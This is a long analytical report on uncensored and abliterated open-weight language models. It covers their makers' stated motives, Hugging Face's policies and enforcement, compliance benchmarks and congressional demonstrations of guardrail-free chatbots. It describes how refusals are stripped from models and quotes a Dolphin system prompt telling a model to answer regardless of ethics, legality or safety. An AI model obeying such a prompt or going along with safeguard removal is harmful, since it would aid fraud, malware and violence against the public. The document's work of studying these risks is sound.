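Drummer's card for Cydonia 24B v4.3 gives the clearest sign that removing refusals is a means to better role-play and fiction. Its release notes say the new version is much better at role-play but "Might refuse/be more positive", and Drummer released it anyway. The card says Drummer began in mid-2024, wanting to improve models' literary abilities, and that the models are for creativity, usability and entertainment. It lists qualities that users want, including imagination, following instructions and freedom from corporate, religious or political beliefs. It also lists knowledge of ethics, and says the model should be able to moralize about difficult themes without forced cheerfulness. The card has no content warning and mentions "other use cases which require no alignment", which could cover almost anything.

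SicariusSicariiStuff's model cards usually list role-play, creative writing and general tasks as intended uses. The Negative_LLAMA_70B card says the model is "pretty uncensored" but not focused on "unalignment", and rates it 7 out of 10, where 10 means completely uncensored. More than half of its training data came from books, and the creator left out toxic-dpo, the kind of harmful dataset used to train ToxicHermes. The card for Impish Mind 8B, rated 9, says that either uncensoring a model or strictly censoring it makes it somewhat less intelligent, and that this model will probably still refuse some requests.

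The same account publishes models with very different moods. *Fiendish LLAMA 3B* offers low refusals and "Total freedom in RP", while *Angelic Eclipse 12B* is wholesome, steers stories away from sex and takes things slowly. Angelic Eclipse shares almost all its training data with the edgier Impish_Bloodmoon_12B. The creator would have had no reason to make it if compliance were the only goal, but compliance clearly matters too. On the Negative_LLAMA_70B card, the creator advertises a record score on the UGI leaderboard, a ranking of uncensored models. In February 2026 the account also released a separate version of Bloodmoon with the refusals edited out (Featherless, *Impish Bloodmoon 12B Abliterated*, 2026).

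The Pygmalion project, a group that makes open role-play models, states the narrowest purpose and the plainest warning. The card for *Pygmalion-3 12B* says the model is for fictional writing as entertainment and that any other use is out of scope, although the group released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows other uses. The card also says that the group did not train the model to be safe, that the training data includes lewd and offensive text, and that the model may produce such text even when the user's request is innocent. The card for *Mythalion 13B*, a related model, repeats the warning and thanks the role-play service SpicyChat for sponsoring the training of an earlier Pygmalion model.

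Pygmalion-3 barely fits the definition of an uncensored derivative. Its developers trained a base version of Mistral's Nemo model on role-play forums, conversations and creative writing, and didn't add safeguards. The base model probably had few trained refusals to remove.

DavidAU's purpose has become harder to tell over time. He describes the models in his collection *Grand Horror 16.5B+ Horror and Fiction Generation* as suited to every genre of fiction, and the older ones have names like Dark Planet and Gemma The Writer. Most of the newer names contain "Heretic" and "Uncensored" instead. The most downloaded model in the collection, listed with 311,000 downloads, has "CODE" in its name and nothing about fiction. The warnings on the models are mostly about taste. On the card for *L3 V2 Stheno Maid Blackroot Grand HORROR 17B GLM4.7 Thinking UNCENSORED*, the line that warns of graphic horror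 and extreme swearing also calls the model smart, so the warning is partly an advertisement.

Most of these creators remove refusals as one step towards livelier fiction. We can't tell from that goal what else their models will do.

### Sexual content involving minors

The most serious objection to role-play models is that people have used some of them to produce sexual content involving children. Lin and colleagues found such use in applications built on uncensored models, alongside erotic role-play about adults. They count all sexually explicit role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activity, so their totals for that category include lawful adult fiction and can't measure the abuse. But their finding that the abuse occurs doesn't depend on those totals, and arguments about the needs of fiction or the rights of adults don't rebut the objection.

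Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* quotes Hugging Face's ban on "any sexual content involving minors". According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face content policy*, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that someone could use to generate child sexual exploitation material. A role-play model trained on erotic text seems to fall within that rule. Many people use GitHub to publish the applications that run these models. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy forbids projects that encourage or even suggest using language models for such material, and it takes into account how a project is configured and marketed.

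The cards for Negative_LLAMA_70B, Cydonia 24B v4.3 and Pygmalion-3 don't mention minors or describe any step taken to prevent this use. The models' creators may have taken such steps without saying so. Published refusal scores, such as 6 refusals in 100, don't show which requests a model still declines.

Hugging Face's enforcement is weaker than its rules. Lin and colleagues say it acts on uncensored models only after users report them. Transformer found image and video models on the site that broke its ban on non-consensual sexual content, including one depicting an actress as she looked in a film released when she was 15. The company applies the same policy to text models. *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes both the company's statement that it removes models that breach its policies and reports of harmful uploads.

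Hugging Face relies mainly on labels for adult material. *Announcing our new Community Policy* bases the site's approach on consent, including consent to what users see. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a staff member, no-mad, asked one uploader to add a label that puts a notice in front of the model card. At least one of DavidAU's horror models carries this label. The label warns adults who would rather not see such material, but it doesn't change what the model will write.

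AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes an EU ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual content of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament gave final approval in June 2026, with the ban set to take effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators wrote it with "nudifier" apps in mind, and it may not apply to a text model that someone runs at home.

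Creators who retrain a model have more control over what it refuses than those who only suppress refusals. Abliteration weakens refusals in general, but retraining can include examples in which the model declines sexual content involving minors and still plays murderers and adult lovers convincingly. Perplexity's retraining of R1 left refusals about human trafficking in place, which shows that a creator can loosen a model on some subjects but not others. A determined user could still remove the remaining refusals, but the creator would not have released a model without them.

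## Research, security work and business as reasons

Some makers recommend their uncensored models for research, for testing the security of computer systems, or for companies that want control over the model inside a product. Some also earn money or a following from the models, but few model cards list that as a reason.

### Studying a model without refusals

The research argument is sound in principle. A model and its abliterated copy differ by one deliberate edit, so a researcher can put the same questions to both and see what effect the refusals had. Ko needed such pairs to find that a model can stop refusing without changing its position on Taiwan. A published copy also lets other researchers repeat a test on the same weights.

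Anyone can write "for research" on a model card. A real research release would probably link to a paper explaining what the maker wanted to find out. It would include an evaluation of the model's refusals and of any damage to its other abilities. The maker would control access, at least by asking who wants the model and why, and would state the model's known faults and the uses it isn't fit for.

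huihui-ai's *Qwen3 14B abliterated* meets part of this list. The account recommends the model for "research, testing, or controlled environments" and advises against using it in production or in public-facing commercial products. Users must log in, share their contact information and accept these conditions before they can download the files. But the form doesn't ask about their research, and the same page gives a command for getting the model from Ollama, which skips the form. huihui-ai links to its code and test prompts, which would help anyone checking the work, but not to a paper.

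The card does report a test on 320 harmful instructions, which detected no refusal in any of the altered model's answers or in 246 (77%) of the answers from Alibaba's original. The 77% is suspiciously high, because the unaltered models in Sokhansanj's test complied with only 19.2% of unsafe prompts. Either this Qwen model is unusually compliant or huihui-ai's test misses many refusals. huihui-ai calls the test "only a simple judgment" and suggests letting the model write longer answers, so the test may cut answers off before some refusals appear. The account gives no results for reasoning or knowledge.

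Other cards from the account give less detail. huihui-ai's *Qwen3 30B A3B abliterated* has the same form and the same research sentence, but no evaluation. Interfaze's *Huihui GLM 5.2 Abliterated GGUF* reproduces the account's card for GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, which also includes the sentence. Featherless' *Huihui CyberStrike OffSec 35B abliterated* (2026) recommends an altered model for offensive security, meaning attacks on computer systems, in nearly the same terms. Because the wording fits a general chat model and an attack model equally well, it is little evidence of why huihui-ai made either one. The research sentence is also advice to users, placed under "Usage Warnings" beside a line disclaiming responsibility for the consequences. huihui-ai doesn't claim to be doing research itself.

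WhiteRabbitNeo, a group that makes security models, comes closer to stating a research question. On the model card for its 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it says it is releasing its models partly "to assess the societal impact of such an AI". It doesn't say how it will do this, and the card has no paper, evaluation or access form. The licence forbids illegal and military uses, among many others, but the sample code includes an instruction to the model not to refuse.

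*THIS IS A GREATLY DECENSORED MODEL OF THE POPULAR FOUNDATION SEC 8B*, made by running Heretic on a security model from Cisco, comes with the briefest reason. Its card begins with a statement that the model is for educational purposes, then repeats Cisco's description of the original. Cisco describes the original as a base model, so it may have had few refusals to remove.

This doesn't rule out sincere experiments, since a hobbyist can learn a lot from altering a model without writing a paper. huihui-ai describes its method as a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation". That description would suit an experiment, but it fits less well with an account that had published 192 originals by early March 2026, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*.

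### Security testing

Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They often need an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. The request doesn't prove whether the person asking has permission, so a developer who trains a model to refuse criminals will also block some testers.

Andy Manoske is vice president of product at Kindo, the main sponsor of the uncensored model WhiteRabbitNeo. In SecurityWeek's late 2024 report *WhiteRabbitNeo*, he complained that the major models' restrictions stop people from asking security questions about their own infrastructure. WhiteRabbitNeo is meant to find flaws, write exploits to confirm them, and suggest repairs. Manoske said it had to be uncensored to do this, and conceded that adversaries could use it equally well.

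Manoske defended WhiteRabbitNeo on the grounds that adversaries are probably building such models anyway. Kindo thought of it as an AI version of Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing exploits. Many security people disliked Metasploit at first. But according to SecurityWeek, attackers could write their own exploits as fast or faster, while testers gained a quick way to check their systems. The comparison is fair only if attackers already have a model as good as WhiteRabbitNeo. Otherwise, publishing it gives them a capability they lacked, as Metasploit's critics wrongly thought Metasploit would.

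Kindo also tried to make the model less useful to criminals. Manoske said that WhiteRabbitNeo is meant to write exploits that are hard to disguise, so security software will recognize them, because "Genuine pentesters don't need obfuscation." This is a better idea than a warning on a model card, since it would hinder criminals more than most testers. But SecurityWeek reports no test of it, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model or disguise the code by other means. Some testers also need to hide their attacks, because their clients want to know whether anyone would notice.

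WhiteRabbitNeo has since become Deep Hat, a proprietary Kindo product, though the original open project remains available. Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* claims that censored models "refuse large portions of real offensive and investigative work". That is plausible, but Kindo sells the alternative and gives no refusal rate. It also claims that Deep Hat beats models up to four times its size at hacking contests and other security tasks. Those results don't show how much refusals matter, because Kindo also trained the model on security data, which could have improved its scores too. A better test would compare one model before and after someone removed its refusals, using real tasks from authorized security testers and counting both refusals and correct answers.

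Deep Hat also makes free publication less necessary for meeting testers' needs. It runs within a customer's own environment, so a client's data stays private. Kindo can also find out who its customers are, which WhiteRabbitNeo can't do for a model anyone can download. Testers who can't afford commercial software would still have a reason to want the free version.

Hobbyists give the same reason in advertising language. *Dolphin3 Cyber 8B GGUF* promises no refusals on security topics and calls the model perfect for security professionals who need confidentiality. An unaltered model running on their own computer would be just as confidential. A second account has published the same model card text, so at least one uploader may have copied the reason along with the files.

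### Medical and other professional questions

The makers also argue that a model that refuses dangerous-sounding questions doesn't help people who have a lawful reason to ask them. A pharmacist may need to know which combination of drugs is fatal, and a lawyer defending a fraud case needs to know how the fraud worked. The makers put much less effort into this argument than into the one about security.

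Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models. In SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), co-founder Jesse Proudman mentions people who ask chatbots about medical problems, legal issues, job negotiations and relationships. His point is about privacy, since a data breach, a disgruntled employee or a government subpoena could expose those conversations.

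Removing refusals also doesn't add medical knowledge to a model. A pharmacist needs the right dose, and a count of refusals doesn't measure whether the model gives it. huihui-ai tells users to review the altered model's output carefully, which is sensible, but having to check the output makes the model less useful to someone who needs a quick answer.

### A reason that costs nothing to write

The main objection to all these reasons is that anyone can claim "research" or "professional use". Someone who wanted to supply fraudsters could paste huihui-ai's warning onto a model card, and users can ignore the warning. Lin and colleagues studied the open uncensored models behind a set of web applications and found that the applications were using at least 25.5% of them in breach of their licences.

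Makers can reply that some users need these models for research or security work, even though anyone can claim to be doing it. Security testers ask for things that developers train models to refuse, and researchers who study harmful answers need a model that will give some. The Oversight Board found that commercial models refused lawful political requests, so they probably refuse some lawful security work too.

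Some professionals need models that refuse less, but a sentence about them on a model card is poor evidence that the maker had them in mind. Better evidence would be something that takes effort or turns some users away, such as a careful evaluation, a check on who is asking, or an attempt like Kindo's to make exploits easy to detect.

### Venice.ai and the business of fewer refusals

Proudman and Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, founded Venice in 2024. Its service passes users' questions to many models, and the company says it doesn't log conversations and removes many of the filters that competing products use.

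Venice commissioned the creator of the Dolphin models to make Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition from a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The model's card, which FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* reproduces, calls it a collaborative project. Both could be true, and neither source gives a price. The card repeats the Dolphin project's complaints about the big AI companies and addresses them to businesses that build products on those companies' models.

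The model came out in mid-2025, and sellers advertised its low refusal rate. OpenRouter's *About Venice Uncensored* (2025), a notice from a marketplace for AI models, lists refusal rates of 2.2% for the model, 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The notice doesn't describe the test or identify the Claude model. If Claude refused 71% of the prompts, most of them were presumably requests that companies train their models to decline. The figures therefore show how the model handles such requests, but give little indication of how often a business would meet a refusal in ordinary work.

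Volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. The accounts that made them, including mradermacher and bartowski, also convert hobbyists' models. Anyone can use the weights without Venice's permission, and other companies also sell access to them. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists the model at $0.20 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $0.90 for a million of output, while Featherless' *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* (2025) lists it at $0.70 and $1.16. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that use either this model or Venice's paid connection for software developers. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

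A company can benefit from paying for a model even if it lets competitors have it. Most people don't own a computer that can run dphn's *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* at full precision, which takes more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory according to Dolphin, so many of them will pay someone else to run it. The free copies also advertise Venice.ai, because "Venice" is part of the model's name. When the account Andri1 re-uploaded the model, the card still described the project "we undertook with Venice.ai".

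Venice supplies models and also takes them from hobbyists. It sells access to a version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash made with Heretic, and to the role-play model from Dolphin, at $0.50 per million input tokens. In *Abliterated Model(s) Offerings*, a request on the company's feedback site, a user asked it to add particular models by Drummer and huihui-ai. Venice has also kept working with Dolphin. TAO Daily's *Venice Just Trained Its Flagship Uncensored Model on Bittensor* reports that version 1.2 of their model can interpret images and handle four times as much text at once.

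By July 2026 Venice had more than 3.5 million registered users and had raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. The company said it had become profitable in the first quarter. But it also sells privacy and access to mainstream models such as Claude and Gemini, and it hasn't published how much of its income depends on the uncensored models.

Venice concedes that its lighter limits raise questions about misuse, and says it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity. Safeguards on its own service don't apply to the 73 copies. Dolphin supplies a system prompt on the role-play model's card for making the model as uncensored as possible. The prompt tells the model to answer regardless of "ethics, legality, morality, or any safety concerns".

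### Donations, followers and products

Most producers have no investors. On its cards, huihui-ai asks for likes, followers and bitcoin donations, adding that "a cup of coffee can do it". By the time it published the GLM-5.2 card, it had also set up a page on Ko-fi, a site for small donations. It doesn't disclose on the cards how much people give. The requests show that huihui-ai wants money, but it may have other motives too.

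A free model can also lead to a paid product. WhiteRabbitNeo's model card had links to its web app and to Kindo at the top, and Kindo later turned the project into Deep Hat. Dolphin's work for Venice began with models that Hartford and others had released for free. Money from Venice can't have motivated Hartford's essay, though, because he published it a year before the company existed.

### Why redistributors make copies

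Redistributors mostly describe their work as a service. mradermacher runs a public page where anyone can ask for a compressed copy of a model, and the page had about 3,000 discussions by early 2026. A puzzled user, EssamDad, asked for a model there and was told that the page exists so that people can run models on normal consumer hardware (*url*).

In the thread *Info*, another user, sin2piusc, suspected that a business was behind mradermacher's 5,401 models and asked how the account made money. mradermacher replied that it had made none, and that it had started converting models because "Nobody did them for me". A helper said they lent the account hardware for free because few private individuals could otherwise run large models. This is the account's own claim, but nobody in the thread offered evidence against it.

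mradermacher also said that most of the copies were not requests. Public demand therefore explains only part of its output, and the account chooses many of the models itself. The Venice model shows how a request works. After Dolphin replaced the original files with version 1.2, douganger, in *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, asked for a new copy. A member of the team asked a colleague to queue it under a separate name, because the update had changed so much that they wanted to keep the old version available as well. Their comments were about image input and context length, and nobody mentioned refusals.

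Smaller converters describe similar limits and interests. *EXL3 Quantization Requests* describes a personal, community-driven project that chooses models based partly on their popularity and the available computing power. *Model Requests* prefers models for creative writing and role-play, accepts none above 12 billion weights, and refers people with larger ones to mradermacher. Robinson Labs' *Request a quant or abliteration* invites requests both for smaller files and for models altered to remove refusals.

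For some converters, uncensored models are incidental. According to 10a Labs, they make up about 6% of RichardErkhov's more than 26,000 models and 45% of the relevant output of mlx-community, a group of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers. 10a Labs puts mradermacher's share at 80%, which looks too high. It counted 2,905 uncensored copies from the account up to March 2026, which would imply about 3,600 models in total. But sin2piusc had already cited a total of 5,401 in discussion number 195, long before the page reached number 3,000. That total puts the share at 54% or less.

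Triangle104 is harder to describe as a neutral service, because 74% of the models it chose to publish had names or descriptions containing words associated with uncensoring. Its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face.

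## The case against publishing these models

Drummer wants livelier fiction, Kindo wants to help security testers, and mradermacher wants people to be able to run models at home. In their best argument, critics accept all three reasons as sincere but say that a maker's motive stops mattering once the model is public.

### Why a good motive doesn't limit the harm

The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone can download a published model, so the novelist and the fraudster get the same file.
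2. Abliteration suppresses refusals in general, so a model altered to write about murder will probably help with a scam too.
3. The maker can't choose the users or watch them. Hugging Face doesn't publish who downloads a model, and the model then runs offline.
4. The maker can't recall the model. Deleting the repository leaves every downloaded copy working.
5. The harm therefore depends on who downloads the model, what it can do, and what those people could have done without it. It doesn't depend on why the maker published it.

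Critics stress different risks. Lin and colleagues describe how a criminal can search Hugging Face for an uncensored model that suits the job and build it into a service without ever meeting the developer who uploaded it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs points out that a producer can't recall copies held by other accounts. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, is more worried about capability. According to Stokel-Walker, he told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models are almost as good as the leading closed ones, and that anyone can now have this ability "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz has a commercial interest in this warning, because CrowdStrike sells protection against attackers.

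Access forms do little to screen users. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal on newer and older models, describes releasing its altered versions of one model behind a form that records each person's contact details and then approves the request automatically. The paper concedes that the form doesn't limit who can get the weights. A maker could check every request by hand, but any approved user could still pass the file on.

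*Guardrails Under Test*, an article about a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, accepts the sceptics' point that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, but argues that this makes altered models more worrying. An altered model on a private computer has all of these qualities, and no provider can log the requests or cut the user off. The article still explicitly supports publishing open-weight models, and asks developers to build refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model. So a person can oppose the publication of altered copies and still want companies to release the originals, even though the altered copies are made from them.

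### How often altered models comply

There is good evidence that the alterations work. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that altered models complied with 80.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. The gap held for prompts about fraud, psychological manipulation, physical harm and social disorder. Compliance didn't depend much on size, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models with 70 billion.

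Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with 55 prompts. Uncensored models complied with 69.29% of them, and models with safeguards complied with 23.12%. Some of the models they call uncensored never had safeguards, so part of this gap may come from differences between developers rather than from alterations to the models.

Comparing a model with altered copies of itself avoids that problem. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* reports a test of a Google model and 12 altered versions on 400 harmful prompts, with another language model judging all 5,200 answers. The most compliant version complied with 89.8% of the prompts. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports a much smaller test, using six sensitive prompts in Polish and English. The two original models refused nearly all of them, while huihui-ai's altered copies refused at most 17%. Tech Against Terrorism tested two altered models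 on requests for help with terrorism. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them.

These tests used different prompts, models and judges, so the exact percentages aren't comparable. But in all of them, the altered models answered most of the requests that developers train models to refuse.

### What compliance leaves out

A model complies in these tests when it does what the prompt asks. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also counts partial answers as compliance. Tech Against Terrorism has a separate category, hedged compliance, for answers that open with a refusal and then give the full content. These made up 15% of all answers in its benchmark.

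A compliance score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, whether the user could have found it with a search engine, or whether anyone acts on it. A model that writes broken malware may get the same score as one whose malware runs. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 and Llama 3 score how harmful the answers were, but those scores are still based only on the text.

Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. When Anthropic removed the model's safety restrictions, it complied with every request in a separate set of harmful ones. So a model can comply every time and still fail at hard tasks most of the time. A 12% success rate is still worrying, because an attacker can have the model try again.

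*Guardrails Under Test* treats "uplift" as more important than compliance. Uplift is how far a model's answer goes beyond what the person could have put together from public sources. To measure it, Tech Against Terrorism ran web searches equivalent to each prompt, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. Of the 27 models tested, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

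Only two of those 27 models were altered, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their safety training. This complicates the case against altered models, because they only add the harm that a criminal couldn't do with an unaltered one. Criminals can also lie to unaltered models. In the same benchmark, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the prompt gave research as the reason instead of an intention to cause harm. That is still far below the altered models' 89% and 100%. A company that hosts a model can also close the accounts of users it finds suspicious.

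Compliance scores can also understate the danger. Samuel Hunter studies terrorists' use of AI at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. He told NPR, in the report Michigan Public carried, that he worries more about the way some altered models encourage users than about the information they provide. A lonely person who is considering violence might need encouragement more than instructions, and a test that scores one answer to one question doesn't measure encouragement.

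Evidence of actual use is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to another who wanted to make scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, but that count covers AI tools in general. These cases show that people with bad intentions look for altered models, but not how many crimes would have failed without one.

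### The demonstrations in Congress

On 22 April 2026, NCITE and the Homeland Security Committee of the US House of Representatives let lawmakers type requests into models without guardrails. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, argued that most of the tools were easy to get, which makes it more likely that the wrong person will get one.

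The demonstration showed that the models would answer dangerous questions, but it didn't show that their answers would help anyone cause harm. Another member, Gabe Evans, said that the models answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb. An answer can sound confident without giving a workable design, and Nickel doesn't report that anyone checked the answers. Building a bomb also takes material that no model can supply. The presenters concealed the models' names, so nobody outside the room can repeat the test.

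NCITE returned on 1 September to give demonstrations for the whole Congress. According to NCITE (2026), a congressional staffer got a step-by-step plan for a terrorist attack from the chatbot, then asked, "Should I do this?", and it answered yes. Don Bacon, the representative for Omaha, hadn't heard of abliterated models before.

Lawmakers have so far found it easier to write rules for companies than for people who upload models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but nobody can do it with a copy on a stranger's laptop.

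Limiting open models also faces political resistance. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed labs want the government to eliminate their open-source competition. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Sacks was defending open models in general, not altered copies, but the point about competition applies to both, since an American rule against uploads would leave foreign sites free to host the same files.

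### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the two clauses of Hugging Face's policy most relevant to hacking. The site bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", but neither clause mentions refusals.

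The clause about design supports Stokel-Walker's narrow reading of the policy, but the clause about malicious code is harder to interpret. An altered model will often write malware if a user asks, but so will some unaltered models, and Hugging Face is very unlikely to intend to ban every model that will.

The uploader's duty to reduce the risk of misuse covers "pro-terror material" as well as child sexual exploitation material. Removing a model's refusals seems to increase that risk, so this clause looks like the best basis for taking altered models down. It may not apply to everyone, because ConductAtlas' summary applies the duty to users generally but the same page labels it a duty of Australian users. Hugging Face could also act without this clause, because it reserves the right to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary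 ML-Related Content Moderation*.

Nvidia's purchase doesn't seem to have changed the written rules. Huang announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion, and promised that the site would keep supporting open models "from every model builder". He didn't mention altered models in the announcement. The policy was still dated 10 April 2025 when the archive ConductAtlas last captured it on 21 October, and the archive had recorded no changes.

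### What Hugging Face enforces

The model the company removed in October 2026 was a version of GLM-5.3 that the account Audnai had labelled abliterated "for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai, with no mention of hacking in its name, was still available in November to anyone who accepted its conditions. Audnai claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

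If the name made the difference, Hugging Face is applying its rule to how uploaders describe their models rather than to what the models do, and an uploader could comply by deleting three words. The critics would probably consider this the wrong test, since a criminal can use either model.

Hugging Face applies the rule unevenly, even if it is read as a rule about stated purpose. In *GLM 5.3 CRACK Abliterated NVFP4*, the account dealignai advertises a model "tuned for offensive security" that complies with requests for exploits and payloads. Stokel-Walker reports that the makers of a dealignai model claim to have tested it generating working keyloggers and ransomware, which are plainly malicious code. dealignai could answer that security testers have permission to break in. That would be a defence under the clause about unauthorized access, but not obviously under the one about malicious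 code. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

Lin and colleagues urge the company to look for violations itself instead of waiting for users' reports. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that the team is "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", including content that people report. Tousignant didn't answer a follow-up question about proactive work.

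Outside pressure on Hugging Face has concentrated on images. MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026) summarises AI Forensics' finding that the site bans such material but lacks tools to prevent it. Two days later, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress published a letter asking what, "if anything", the company was doing to protect women and children. Neither concerned text models without refusals, but both suggest that the company's enforcement is weak in areas where its rules are much clearer.

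Lin and colleagues found Hugging Face's adult-audience mark on only 16.52% of the uncensored models they identified. The mark displays a notice that users can click through, so wider use would inform people but wouldn't keep many of them out.

The redistributor Triangle104 has disappeared from Hugging Face, and the reason is unclear. The account had 936 compressed copies of uncensored models there when 10a Labs collected its data, and 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them. If Hugging Face did, it acted against far more models than it did in October, but the account's owner may have chosen to leave.

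### The makers' replies

Makers reply that the information is available elsewhere, which is the point of Weidmann's comparison between a model and a search engine. The argument works for facts that a search engine finds just as quickly. It works less well for a scam script written for one victim, or for encouragement, because a search engine doesn't write to order or praise the user's plan. Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with web searches also counts against the argument. A better reply would be that unaltered models provide much of the same help, which that benchmark supports.

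Another reply is that the tools are already public. Anyone can run Heretic, and somebody has usually altered a popular model already. This answers the critics' argument directly, because an upload causes only the harm that people couldn't have done without it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* checked the ten models in question and found that other people had already published altered versions of nine. The author put the access form on the tenth. The author also withheld altered versions of Google's Gemma 2, even though others had released some, because Google's terms forbid attempts to get around safety filters.

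The reply is strong for the tenth altered copy of an old model but weak for the first altered copy of a new and more capable one. It also can't justify the practice as a whole, because it depends on other people having already published copies. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that there is a gap between that and distributing the models to everyone. Distribution also reaches people who would download a finished model but wouldn't bother to make one.

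Critics claim that publishing these models leads to more fraud. Saying that users bear responsibility, as the knife disclaimer does, doesn't answer this claim, because blaming the fraudster doesn't return the victim's money. Holding users responsible also requires finding them, which is harder when they run a model offline.

Some makers and sellers answer that the benefits outweigh the harm. Abliteration.ai, which offers altered models through a website and an API, markets itself with this argument. Its co-founder, Devon, wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Weidmann claims that most of the demand for abliterated models comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Stokel-Walker's findings. Catherine Flick,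 a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risks. Neither Weidmann nor Flick can cite good figures, because it is hard to track who uses the models offline.

This reply answers the argument, since a large enough benefit could justify some harm. But it supports giving defenders access more than it supports publishing the models, since a seller such as Kindo can find out who its customers are.

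Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn". Arditi reportedly wants researchers to look for a middle way that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all of its limits. That would probably suit novelists better than security testers, who need some of the answers that developers most want to withhold.

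## How concentrated the uploading is

Hugging Face could cut the supply of altered models by acting against a few accounts only if those accounts provide most of it, and whether they do depends on the measure. More than a thousand accounts have made original altered models, and no small group dominates. But three accounts published about half of the compressed copies, and models from five accounts received about three fifths of the downloads.

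### How three studies found their models

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched repository names, tags and model cards for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay". The resulting set, which excludes models that don't generate text but keeps doubtful cases, contained 8,608 repositories under 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. It includes accounts that only converted models as well as those that altered them.

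For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected every repository from 15 producers already known to be prolific. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates into originals, compressed copies, merges, harmful datasets and false matches, which left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, including 178 datasets. Of the three studies, only this one counts producers and redistributors separately.

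Lin and colleagues also used a keyword search to find most of the 17,104 candidates they examined, with 15 terms such as "NSFW" and "lewd". They traced family links only afterwards, to pick out the 11,598 models they count as uncensored. They don't report each account's share, so their results can't be used to measure how concentrated the uploading is, but they do help in checking the other two studies.

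The main results are as follows.

| What is counted | Study | Accounts | Share of the leading accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 10a Labs | At least 1,055 | Top 22: 31% |
| Compressed copies | 10a Labs | At least 1,011 | Top 3: 52% |
| All repositories | Sokhansanj | 1,303 | The 20 most downloaded: 54% |
| Downloads | Sokhansanj | 1,303 | Top 5: 60.6%; top 20: 85.8% |

### Originals

10a Labs found 3,471 originals from at least 1,055 producers. Just 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, or about 49 each. In contrast, 61% of the producers, about 644 accounts, published only one each, and together they made about 19% of the originals.

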